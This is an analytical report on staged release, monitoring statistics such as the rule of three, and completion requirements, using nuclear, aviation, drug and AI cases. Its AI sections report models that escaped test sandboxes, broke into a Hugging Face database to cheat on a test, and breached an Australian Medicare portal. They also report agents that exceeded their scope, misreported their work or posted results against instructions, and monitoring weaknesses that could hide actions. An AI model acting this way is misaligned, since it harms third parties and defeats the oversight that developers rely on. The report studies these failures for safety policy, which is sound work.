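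| EU field trial | A limited release | Effects of widespread and long-term use |

### Shoreham

The Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island, New York, shows the risk of leaving a decisive regulatory question until the end. The Long Island Lighting Company received a construction permit in 1973, when the predecessor of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required much less emergency planning. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the NRC began to require detailed plans for the area within about 10 miles of a plant. By then the company had built much of Shoreham.

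In 1983 Suffolk County, where the plant stood, concluded that people could not evacuate safely. Long Island is narrow, and residents to the east would have had to travel towards the plant to leave by road. Governor Mario Cuomo supported the county. The company essentially finished the reactor in 1984, and in 1985 the NRC allowed it to run at up to 5 percent power.

The low-power stage limited the harm an accident could cause and produced evidence about the reactor, but the tests could not help settle the dispute, which was about roads and local government. The tests also made parts of the plant radioactive, which made it more expensive to dismantle.

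Shoreham eventually cost about $6 billion, compared with an early estimate of less than $100 million. In 1987 the NRC changed its rules so it could license a plant based on the company's own emergency plan if state and local governments refused to take part. It reasoned that officials would do their best to protect people in a real emergency, whatever they had said beforehand. The NRC granted a full-power licence in April 1989, but the company had already agreed to hand the plant over to the state for one dollar. Shoreham never operated commercially, and customers paid for much of it through higher electricity bills.

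Money already spent creates pressure to grant permission, even if everyone reasons correctly. Suppose a plant costs 6 to build, its electricity is worth 7, and the expected harm from running it is 2. Before construction, the project is worth 7 − 6 − 2 = −1, and nobody should build it. After construction, the 6 is spent either way, so running the plant is worth 7 − 2 = 5. The risk is the same, but refusing permission now would forgo that 5. A regulator who judges only whether the plant is safe enough should ignore the 5, but the plant's owner, customers and politicians will not.

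The same pressure could arise at Darlington. OPG has provided a financial guarantee of C$167 million to clear the site if the project stops before fuel arrives, but this would not recover what OPG had spent on the reactor. BLG (2025), a law firm, gives the budget for all four planned reactors as C$20.9 billion.

Regulators should settle a question before construction if a bad answer would stop the project and building the plant would not help answer it. The NRC introduced Part 52 in 1989, the year Shoreham's owner gave up the plant, so that applicants could resolve more questions about the design and site, including emergency plans, before spending most of the money. The drawback is that they must commit to more of the design before learning anything from building it.

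### Release now, wait or start small

A calculation can show when waiting or starting small is better than releasing a product to everyone at once. Suppose a release brings a benefit of 3, but there is a 5 percent chance that the product is dangerous and causes a loss of 100. On average, releasing it now is worth 3 − 0.05 × 100 = −2.

The developer could instead wait for a test that costs 0.5 per product, including the benefits lost during the delay, and catches 80 percent of dangerous products. Out of 100 such products, 5 are dangerous and the test catches 4. The developer releases the other 96, for a total benefit of 288. Subtracting the loss of 100 from the one dangerous product released and 50 for the tests leaves a net benefit of 138, or 1.38 per product.

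Alternatively, the developer could release every product to a tenth of its users first. If harm is proportional to the number of users, the first stage brings a benefit of 30 and the five dangerous products cause a loss of 50. If this stage also reveals four of the five, 96 products go on to the remaining users, bringing a further benefit of 259 and a loss of 90. The net benefit of both stages is 149, or 1.49 per product.

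But if a dangerous product can cause the whole loss with only a tenth of the users, the loss in the first stage is 500 instead of 50. Stopping afterwards then prevents none of the loss, and the value falls to about −2.1.

| Choice | Average value per product |
|---|---|
| Never release | 0 |
| Release to everyone now | −2 |
| Wait for the test | 1.38 |
| Release to a tenth of users first, harm proportional to users | 1.49 |
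| Release to a tenth first, which can cause the whole loss | −2.1 |
| Wait for the test, then release to a tenth first, harm proportional to users | 2.08 |

The last row assumes that the two checks miss dangerous products independently.

These figures assume that the developer knows the chance is 5 percent, stops whenever it finds a danger, and never mistakes a safe product for a dangerous one. If the test wrongly blocked a tenth of the safe products, waiting would be worth about 1.1. The calculation also weights each loss only by its probability, so someone who especially wants to avoid catastrophes would be more inclined to wait.

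The small release has only a narrow advantage over waiting, which disappears if keeping the other 90 percent of users waiting reduces the value by more than 0.11, or if the first stage can cause more than about 13 percent of the whole loss. The advantage also depends on how much the first users reveal. If they reveal only half of the dangerous products, the value of starting small falls from 1.49 to 0.18. Making the first stage smaller is safer only up to a point, because it also gives the developer fewer chances to notice a problem. If the danger is rare, even a first stage with no problems may be weak evidence that the product is safe.

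The case for waiting over immediate release is much stronger. With the same test, waiting is better whenever the chance of danger exceeds about 0.6 percent.

### Limited access to AI models

AI developers sometimes give a new model to selected users before a wider release, or instead of one. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, mainly so they could find and fix flaws in important software. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra more widely but at first limited its advanced cyber functions to selected users.

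Developers can release a model first to people who are unlikely to misuse it and who benefit most from early access, which can be better than releasing it to a random tenth of users. If defenders repair flaws before attackers get a similar tool, the first stage may make the next one safer.

Carefully chosen users provide less evidence about misuse than the general public would. If a hundred security companies use a model for months without attacking anybody, the developer has mostly learned that it chose trustworthy companies. It still has to test the safeguards against people trying to get past them. Selected users can provide better evidence about accidents, such as an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) exceeding its instructions during ordinary work.

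The number of users also matters less for accidents of this kind than for misuse. Misuse usually requires a malicious user, so having fewer users reduces the opportunities for it. But an agent could break into other systems on its own while working for one trustworthy user. To address that danger, the developer has to limit what the agent can reach, for example by restricting its network access, as well as who can use it.

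### OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public. The company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model fell slightly short in staying within its authorised scope and in how it reported its work to users, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within scope and stopping it from giving up too easily. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at persisting with a task, which makes an agent more useful but may also make it more likely to look for a way around a restriction. Inaccurate reporting by the agent makes this problem worse, because users may not notice that it has exceeded its instructions.

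The decision shows that a developer can stop even when the shortfall is small and the model has real advantages, but OpenAI or its rivals might not do so again under more commercial pressure. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but wanted independent oversight, so that such choices would not depend only on a company's voluntary process. Reactor owners already need someone else's approval to continue past a hold point.

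Andrea Baronchelli, a professor at City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but said the public information did not show how likely it was to cause harm. He argued that tests of single agents cannot always predict how groups of them will behave. A developer that tests one agent, then gives thousands of users access to groups of agents, may therefore be widening access faster than its evidence justifies.

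### Testing and internal use as exposure

Withholding a model from the public does not remove the danger if the developer is still testing or using it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had cheated on a cybersecurity test. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that the models, running without their usual safeguards, left OpenAI's isolated test environment and broke into a Hugging Face database that held the answers. Neither of the versions involved was available to the public.

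OpenAI had deliberately switched off the safeguards before anyone knew how dangerous the models were. The isolated environment and the monitoring should have made up for this, but the models escaped the environment, and *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the monitoring failed to flag what they were doing. Anthropic's Claude models also broke into three companies during tests that lacked the monitoring Anthropic uses for public versions.

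The calculation above treated the test as harmless. If the test itself had a 1 percent chance of causing the full loss of 100, waiting would be worth 0.38 instead of 1.38. With a 2 percent chance, waiting would be worth −0.62, and the developer would do better to abandon the product than to test it that way.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that such an incident was like a new aircraft crashing during a test flight and hitting people who were not even passengers. AI testing also compares poorly with reactor testing, because OPG can build almost an entire plant and test its systems before any fuel arrives, while a trained AI model already has its capabilities when the first serious tests begin. The nearest equivalent to testing without fuel is to run the model without network access or powerful tools, then add them one at a time. This limits the harm but also leaves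 out the conditions in which some dangers would appear.

Developers can apply hold points to internal use too. Before the Hugging Face disclosure, OpenAI had withdrawn another unreleased model from its staff, partly because the model had posted benchmark results publicly against instructions. OpenAI restored access after improving its safeguards. However, it withdrew the model only after the model had misbehaved, and Transformer calculated that OpenAI told the public at least ten weeks after the incident.

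American state laws did little to require earlier checks. Only one of the three laws, California's SB 53, was in force when Transformer reviewed them in July 2026. It requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use and to send the state regular summaries, but it sets no minimum standard for their safety practices. Illinois will require outside audits from 2028, but the auditors will check only whether a company follows its own plan, even if that plan is poor.

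### Weighing delay against acting early

Delay does harm. If a reactor opens later, older power stations run for longer, and if defenders cannot use a security tool, flaws stay unfixed. In the example, the test is worth waiting for as long as it costs less than 1.88. Above that, never releasing the product would be better than testing it, and releasing it untested would still be the worst choice.

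Regulators can reduce these costs by working faster. The NRC completed its technical review of Kemmerer in less than 18 months, nine months sooner than it first estimated. A quicker review is a clear improvement if it finds the same problems. In the example, halving the cost of the test adds 0.25 to the value of waiting, but that gain disappears if the share of dangerous products the test catches falls by about five percentage points.

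Opponents of an AI slowdown also argue that restrictions could allow China to overtake the United States. If a rival is going to release an equally dangerous model anyway, waiting prevents less harm. For example, if half of the loss would happen regardless, the advantage of waiting over immediate release would fall from about 3.4 to 1.4. Waiting would still be better unless the delay itself caused much larger losses. The argument depends on how much harm the rival would cause anyway and how much would be lost by waiting, and neither can be estimated just from the claim that there is a race.

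Experts who welcomed OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra disagreed about what should happen next. Baronchelli wanted companies to slow deployment while continuing the research needed to understand the risks. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield thought slowing down was irrelevant and that governments should set enforceable rules. These positions are compatible, because a rule could require certain evidence before each stage without specifying how long a company takes to obtain it.

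The risk of waiting also depends on whether exposure has begun. If TerraPower waits for an answer before loading fuel at Kemmerer, the public faces no radiation risk from the reactor in the meantime. When the Tokyo Electric Power Company waited for experts to agree about tsunamis, its reactors at Fukushima Daiichi kept running without adequate protection. An AI developer that postpones a release but keeps running the model internally, with access to the internet, is closer to Tokyo Electric's position, so it needs to restrict the model while it waits.

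## Learning from operation: monitoring and its statistical limits

If the first stage of a release passes without a failure, a regulator or developer can calculate how high the failure rate might still be, and the result is often uncomfortably high. All 24 Space Shuttle flights before the Challenger disaster returned their crews safely, but that record was compatible with a risk of nearly 12 percent per flight.

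### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with the same probability *p* every time someone uses it, and one use does not affect another. The chance of *n* uses in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

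p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the result is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. The approximation is good except for very short records:

| Uses without a failure | Exact upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 24 (the Shuttle before Challenger's last flight) | 11.7% | 12.5% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% |

If the true rate were above the bound, a clean record would occur less than 5 percent of the time. The probability that the rate is below the bound is not necessarily 95 percent, because it also depends on what people had reason to believe beforehand.

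The rule shows that a first stage without failures proves little about a much larger second stage. After *n* uses without a failure, a failure rate of 3/n is still possible. If the developer then allows 10n more uses, the expected number of failures at that rate is 10n × 3/n = 30, whatever the value of *n*. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero.

A developer can limit this by growing more slowly. If each stage is as large as all the earlier ones combined, a failure rate equal to the bound would produce an expected 3 failures per stage. Ten such doublings would take a product from 1,000 uses to about a million. The bound halves at each stage only if that stage has no failures. A single failure in n uses raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

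### How much operation would be enough

Showing with 95 percent confidence that a system's failure rate is below *p* takes about 3/*p* uses without a failure. Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this calculation to autonomous cars in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study. Road accidents in the United States killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven, so autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one fatal accident happened, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

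*CUBICS* (2026), which proposes a way to estimate the safety of machine-learning components in vehicles, likewise says it is impractical to demonstrate safety against rare catastrophic events through mileage alone. Less serious harm is easier to measure. If injuries were 50 times as common as deaths, 5.5 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that self-driving cars caused injuries no more often than human drivers.

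Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) considered a much stricter target, the one aircraft designers set for the most critical systems, of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Confirming this by testing would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one test rig. Littlewood and Strigini also showed that someone who starts with no view about the failure rate, and then sees a system run for a period without failing, should give it only an even chance of running that long again without failing. The chance that it will run for a further ten times as long is 1 in 11.

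The same difficulty affects nuclear plants. To confirm a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁴ per year, a reactor would need to run for 30,000 years without core damage. After 40 years without core damage, the upper bound is still about 7 percent per year, more than 700 times the frequency to be confirmed. A plant's own accident record therefore provides almost no evidence about whether its probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is right, so owners have to monitor things that fail more often.

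### Building confidence from early operation

Engineers usually have some confidence in a system before it operates, based on design reviews, tests and experience with similar systems. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini developed a method for combining this prior confidence with evidence from early operation. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), the method ties each stage of deployment to a lower bound on the probability that the system will run without failure for a limited time ahead.

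A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose engineers are 90 percent confident before release that a system has no dangerous fault. If it does have one, they know nothing about how often it causes failures, so they assume whichever failure rate *q* makes the forecast worst. After *n* uses without a failure, the chance of completing *m* more is at least the lowest value, over all *q*, of

[0.9 + 0.1(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [0.9 + 0.1(1 − q)ⁿ]

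A very high failure rate would probably have shown up already, and a very low one would probably not cause a failure in the next stage. The worst case is somewhere in between, and it depends on the size of the next stage:

| Size of the next stage | Highest chance of a failure, with 90% prior confidence | Chance of a failure, starting with no view |
|---|---|---|
| n/10 uses | 0.4% | 9% |
| n uses | 2.6% | 50% |
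| 10n uses | 7.3% | 91% |

Without any early operation, the worst case would be 10 percent for a stage of any size, because a faulty system might fail at its first use. A first stage without failures therefore gives good grounds for a second stage of similar size but adds little support for one ten times as large.

The result also depends heavily on the engineers' prior confidence. If they were only 50 percent sure that the system had no dangerous fault, the chance of failure in an equally large second stage could be as high as 17 percent instead of 2.6 percent. An incomplete risk assessment can provide some of that confidence, but if the engineers are overconfident, the calculated chance of failure will be too low. The calculation also does not reduce the risk in the first stage, so a failure there has to be tolerable.

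### What the calculations assume

Above all, these calculations assume that conditions stay the same. Challenger's last launch took place on a colder morning than any earlier shuttle launch, and the cold stiffened the rubber seals that failed. The 24 earlier successes, all in warmer weather, were weak evidence about that flight, whatever upper bound on the failure rate they implied.

Conditions can also change because people change them. Unlike pump failures, misuse of an AI model involves attackers who look for ways around its safeguards and share what they find. Successful misuse may therefore start the day somebody publishes a jailbreak, even after a month without any.

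The system must also stay the same. An AI developer that replaces its model every two months would, strictly, have to start counting again each time. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity* summarises later work on the same family of methods that lets engineers carry over some confidence from the old version if they can justify assuming that the change was an improvement. That assumption is often hard to justify for AI models. For example, further training made OpenAI's o3 behave better in one test and worse in another.

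The uses must also be independent. If a thousand uses come from ten customers who each repeat one task a hundred times, and failure depends on the task, the evidence is closer to ten uses than to a thousand.

Finally, monitoring may miss failures. If it detects only a fraction *d* of them, a record with no detected failures gives an upper bound of 3/(dn) on the failure rate. If it detects one failure in five, the bound is 15/n, five times the 3/n that would apply if it detected every failure.

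### Monitoring equipment after a change

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's five principles for plant changes include monitoring, which matters most when nobody can predict a change's effect. For example, when an owner relaxes the special requirements for some equipment, they must monitor it to show that the failure rate stays within the assumed increase. According to Drouin and colleagues, this works only if the owner can measure performance quantitatively and the limits on acceptable performance are realistic for the amount of data the plant will produce.

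The second condition is hard to meet. Suppose an owner relaxes the requirements for 100 valves that used to fail once in 1,000 tests, and assumes that the failure rate will at most triple. Operators test each valve four times a year, for a total of 400 tests. They would expect 0.4 failures a year at the old rate and 1.2 at the tripled rate. Even if the rate had tripled, there would be a 30 percent chance of a year with no failures.

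After ten years, the expected number of failures is 4 at the old rate and 12 at triple that rate, a difference large enough to be useful. An owner who investigated after eight or more failures would have a 5 percent chance of a false alarm at the old rate and a 91 percent chance of detecting a tripled one. Ten similar plants that shared their data could gather the same amount of evidence in one year.

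Even then, the owner would learn only how the valves behave in routine tests. The special requirements may exist to make sure a valve works during an earthquake or in steam from a broken pipe, conditions that routine tests don't reproduce.

### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX case shows that monitoring can identify a fault in time and still fail to prevent the next accident. The aircraft had a new flight-control feature, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too high.

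The safety assessment did not keep up with the design. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the tail surface about four times as far. The US Transportation Department's Inspector General, quoted in American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification*, found that Boeing sent the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) no certification documents describing the revision. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training did not. According to Insurance Journal (2020), the FAA first reserved the right to review MCAS itself, then delegated final approval to Boeing late in the process.

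According to the Inspector General, quoted in FlyerTalk's *DOT Inspector General Report Highlights 737 MAX Problems*, Boeing let MCAS depend on a single sensor because its analysis did not rate the risk as catastrophic. But in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result catastrophic. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* says Boeing did not tell the FAA about this test and assumed that airline pilots would react quickly.

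Boeing also had a commercial reason to treat the MAX as similar to the older 737. It had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if Southwest's pilots could not fly the two models interchangeably. Yet the Inspector General concluded, in a report covered by Insurance Journal (2021), that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. The process itself left important people with a serious misunderstanding of MCAS.

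The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. In October 2018 a Lion Air flight crashed 13 minutes after take-off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board (JURIST, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe*, 2020). A refurbished sensor was wrong by 21 degrees, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The sensor had caused the same trouble on the aircraft's previous flight, but that crew recovered with the help of an extra pilot in the cockpit. An alert should have warned them that the aircraft's two sensors disagreed, but it did not work on most MAX aircraft. Several Boeing employees knew this, but Boeing had not told the airlines. The House Transportation Committee believes a working alert could have led mechanics to the sensor before the fatal flight.

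Eight days after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive. It referred crews to existing procedures, according to a 2019 briefing paper by the U.S. House of Representatives. The FAA also analysed the risk of keeping the fleet flying with the directive in force but without a change to MCAS, and an FAA board reviewed the analysis on 11 December 2018. It projected 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths over the life of the fleet (The Columbian, *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*). The House committee described this as about one fatal crash every two years for 30 years, in a fleet expected to reach 4,800 aircraft.

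Flights continued because the FAA regarded the directive as a stopgap until Boeing changed the software. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019, and Boeing was aiming for 12 April. In February 2019, Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, described the Lion Air crash to members of Congress as a "one-off". He later told the committee's staff that pilots were part of the system and that the FAA relied on them to do certain things.

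Waiting looked fairly safe on the FAA's own estimate of 15.4 crashes among 4,800 aircraft over 30 years, which is one per 9,400 aircraft-years. The fleet had only 387 aircraft by March 2019, so the expected number of crashes in the seven months until July was about 0.02. This calculation slightly understates the rate per aircraft, since the fleet would take years to reach 4,800, but not by enough to change the conclusion.

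However, the forecast assumed that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly to a mistaken activation. When the FAA made its forecast, there had been two well-known activations, and one had ended in a crash. If the 1-in-100 figure were right, the chance of at least one crash in two activations would be about 2 percent. Together with Boeing's simulator test, which the FAA had not seen, this was a strong reason to doubt the figure. It was not proof, because other crews might have dealt with the problem without reporting it, and the directive might have helped later crews. If one pilot in four failed to respond correctly, the expected number of crashes before July would be about 0.6, and the chance of at least one would be about 45 percent.

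Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft between the two crashes, so exposure to the fault grew by more than half while the FAA waited. FAA engineers began asking detailed questions about MCAS in January 2019, nearly 20 months after the MAX entered service, according to The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight*. On 10 March, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

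The FAA grounded the fleet three days later, after other countries' regulators had done so. The Inspector General later found that the agency had delayed the grounding to obtain and interpret more detailed data, and had not overruled its own staff, according to AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max*. The grounding lasted 20 months. In January 2020 Boeing recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots, having earlier worked to avoid any requirement for it.

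Later reviews criticised the FAA's forecast for using subjective judgements instead of data and found that the agency lacked measurements of how pilots behave. Better data would have helped, but the FAA could also have tried several values for its untested assumption about pilot behaviour and seen that the case for continuing to fly depended on it.

### The Australian Medicare portal

AI developers may not know that a failure has happened. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was researching medical spending and running inside OpenAI without the usual safeguards. After failing to get non-public data from another agency, it found a way to make the Medicare server carry out the agent's instructions.

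The table follows documents tabled in the Australian parliament, as reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026):

| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips | 83 |
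| 11 September | Australian staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness | 88 |

The agent read parts of internal files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the late notice and said an investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)).

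Of the 83 days, OpenAI took up to 54 to find the breach and another 29 to report it. The delay in finding it reflects a limit of monitoring, because OpenAI found the breach only when it searched back through billions of runs. A deadline could shorten the reporting delay, which resulted from a choice about how to respond.

Failures can accumulate during such a delay. If agents break into an outside system once a week on average, and the developer needs 54 days to discover each case, it should expect nearly eight more before it learns of the first. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, after the Medicare breach but before OpenAI had found it. Faster detection might have given the company about three weeks' warning. OpenAI found the Medicare breach through a review prompted by the larger Hugging Face incident.

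By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Applying the rule of three to OpenAI's apparently clean record in June would have given an upper bound on the failure rate that was far too low, because nobody had been counting most of the failures.

### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

OpenAI reacted much faster to another incident in September. A research model that was not supposed to have internet access exploited a mistake in the network settings and got answers from an outside chatbot. OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models and said it would resume only when confident it had fixed the problem (The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*).

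The incident was a useful warning because it did little direct harm but revealed a weakness that a more dangerous model might also have used. It was also visible, and OpenAI could contain it. OpenAI treated it as evidence about the whole research environment instead of just correcting one setting.

During the 11-day pause, which ended on 1 October, OpenAI barred internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found unknown software flaws and badly configured services that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

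OpenAI actively looked for failures, which gave it better grounds for resuming than two weeks without incident would have. But the word "trivially" leaves open the possibility of harder routes, and OpenAI both set the condition for resuming and judged whether it had been met. It did not announce the resumption until 23 October, three weeks later.

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. A weakness that lets actions go unmonitored lowers the share of failures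 that monitoring detects, which undermines any later claim based on a lack of alarms.

OpenAI could estimate how many flaws remain by having two teams search separately. Suppose each team finds 10 flaws, including 5 that both find. The second team has found half of the first team's flaws, which suggests that it finds about half of all flaws, so there are probably about 20 in total. Together the teams have found 15, leaving about 5. The true number would be higher if both teams tend to find the same easy flaws, which is likely when both consist of copies of similar AI models.

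### Which failures monitoring can catch

Monitoring suits failures that are frequent, noticeable, and reversible. A valve that sticks during a test meets all three requirements. MCAS failures were noticeable but rare, and two of the first three well-known cases killed everyone on board. The Medicare breach did limited damage, but OpenAI overlooked it for weeks.

Counting the milder events that precede a rare failure can sometimes make it easier to monitor. If one malfunction in 100 leads to a crash, counting malfunctions gives 100 times as much data as counting crashes. An AI developer can similarly count how often its agents try to get around restrictions, including the majority of attempts that do no damage. Such counts show whether a problem is becoming more common, but estimating the risk of disaster from them requires knowing how often a mild event becomes a severe one, which the FAA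 had to guess.

Counting failures does not help if the first failure would be the catastrophe. Suppose a developer fears that its model might help somebody release a dangerous pathogen. Twelve months without an attack would leave an upper bound of 22 percent on the monthly probability of an attack, which is useless for deciding whether the model is safe. Monitoring for suspicious requests and banning the users who make them may well stop an attack. But the developer would not see what a thief did with a stolen copy of the model, or recognise a careful user who split the work into innocent-looking questions. For such a danger, the decision to release the model has to rest on evidence gathered beforehand and on safeguards that do not depend on learning from the first attack.

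## Recording the gaps and requiring their completion

Owners and developers who go ahead with an incomplete assessment usually promise to finish it later. A completion requirement turns that promise into a duty to do the missing work by a date or before a stated step. To be enforceable, it needs five parts:

1. a written list of the gaps
2. an owner, meaning a person or organisation with the duty and the resources to fill each gap
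3. a date, or a step that nobody may take until the work is finished
4. a check by somebody independent of the owner
5. a consequence if the work does not arrive

The Tokyo Electric Power Company had some of these parts in place before the Fukushima accident. It had asked experts to study the tsunami hazard, but its reactors could keep running however long the study took. At Darlington, by contrast, Ontario Power Generation cannot pass a hold point until the regulator's staff have accepted the listed documents.

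The fifth part matters most because it decides whether delay helps or hurts the owner. Suppose a product earns $20 million a month, and there is a 30 percent chance that a missing test would take it off the market. If the owner can sell the product in the meantime, delaying the result by a year is worth an average of 0.3 × 12 × $20 million = $72 million, so a $1 million fine will not speed up the test. If the owner cannot sell the product until the test is finished, each month of delay costs an average of 0.7 × $20 million = $14 million.

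### The rule for new reactors

American nuclear regulations include a completion requirement for the probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) of a new plant, 10 CFR 50.71(h). It is easy to mistake for a rule that the PRA must be complete before the owner loads fuel, but the text in eCFR's *Maintenance of records, making of reports* asks for less than that:

| Deadline | What the PRA must cover |
|---|---|
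| Scheduled date for first loading fuel | Initiating events and operating modes that had a standard endorsed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) one year earlier |
| Every four years afterwards | The same, using the standards in effect one year before each upgrade |
| Application to renew the licence | All operating modes and all initiating events |

The requirements at the first deadline therefore depend on which standards exist. According to NRC's *Risk-Informed Activities Technical Guidance Program*, last updated in March 2025, the finished standard for ordinary water-cooled reactors covered only operation at power, and the standard for low power and shutdown was still a draft for trial use. Under this rule alone, such a reactor could start up without a PRA of accidents during shutdown.

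Once the NRC endorses a shutdown standard, owners have to use it at their next upgrade, unless the endorsement came less than a year before, so the longest wait would be just under five years. A hazard that never gets a standard can stay out of the PRA until the owner applies to renew the licence. Combined licences last 40 years, and an owner who wants to be sure of running the plant while the NRC considers a renewal has to apply at least five years before the licence expires. The hazard could therefore be missing from the PRA for about 35 years, and an owner who never applies for renewal never has to add it under this rule.

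The rule also covers only holders of a combined licence. TerraPower chose separate construction and operating permissions for its Kemmerer plant, so the rule does not apply there.

Tying the duty to standards makes sense. Without a standard, an owner could not know what counts as a finished model of, say, earthquakes during shutdown, and nobody could check the model consistently. But a rule copied from this one would currently require almost nothing of AI developers, because no regulator has endorsed standards for assessing the risks of AI models. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, according to the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

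### Peer review against a standard

The NRC relies on peer reviewers for much of the independent checking. Reviewers who did not build the PRA compare it with an endorsed standard and record where it falls short. Industry guidance sets out how the owner then closes those findings. NRC staff can focus on the main assumptions and the problems the reviewers raised, instead of examining the whole model.

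The review produces a written list of gaps, and the owner has to address or explain each one. The reviewers are only partly independent, since most come from the same industry and may share its habits. They also judge the PRA against the standard, so they may overlook anything the standard omits. For example, the 2021 standard for reactors not cooled by ordinary water covers all hazards and operating states except fires inside the plant during low power and shutdown.

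### Medicines approved before the main trial

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has used completion requirements since 1992, when it created accelerated approval during the AIDS epidemic. The FDA can approve a drug for a serious disease based on a substitute measure, such as whether tumours shrink, if the measure is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must also run a confirmatory trial to test whether patients live longer or feel better.

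Many of these trials run late. The US health department's inspector general reported in *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval Raise Concerns* (2022) that 104 approved applications had unfinished trials. Of these, 35 (34 percent) had at least one trial past its original completion date, four of them by more than five years. From 2018 to 2021, Medicare and Medicaid, the two main public insurance programmes, spent over $18 billion on drugs with overdue trials.

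The approval itself causes part of the delay. A patient who can get the drug from a doctor has little reason to join a trial that might assign them to the comparison group. The company also earns money from the drug during the delay, as in the example above.

Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) followed up cancer approvals in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*. They counted each use of a drug separately and found 46 uses that the FDA had approved between 2013 and 2017. These had the following results after a median of 6.3 years:

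| Result | Number of uses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| FDA converted to regular approval | 29 | 63% |
| Withdrawn | 10 | 22% |
| Still undecided | 7 | 15% |
| Confirmatory trial showed longer or better life | 20 | 43% |

The last row overlaps with the others. At least nine uses received regular approval without a trial showing that patients lived longer or better. The FDA often accepted evidence that a drug delayed a cancer's growth. That delay may be worth having, but it does not always lead to a longer life. A completion requirement can therefore fail even when the work is completed, if the regulator accepts evidence that does not answer the original question. The written list has to include the result that would close each gap.

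The consequence can also be slow. In 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births. By 2019 a large trial had found no benefit. The FDA proposed withdrawing approval in 2020, but the manufacturer contested this, and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023, about four years after the trial had failed.

Congress addressed both problems in December 2022. The FDA may now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug, and it must specify conditions for the trial by the date of approval. Companies must report progress about every six months, and the FDA can use a faster procedure to withdraw a drug. Starting the trial early helps because it can recruit patients before they can easily get the drug outside the trial. But the law lets the FDA decide when to require an early start.

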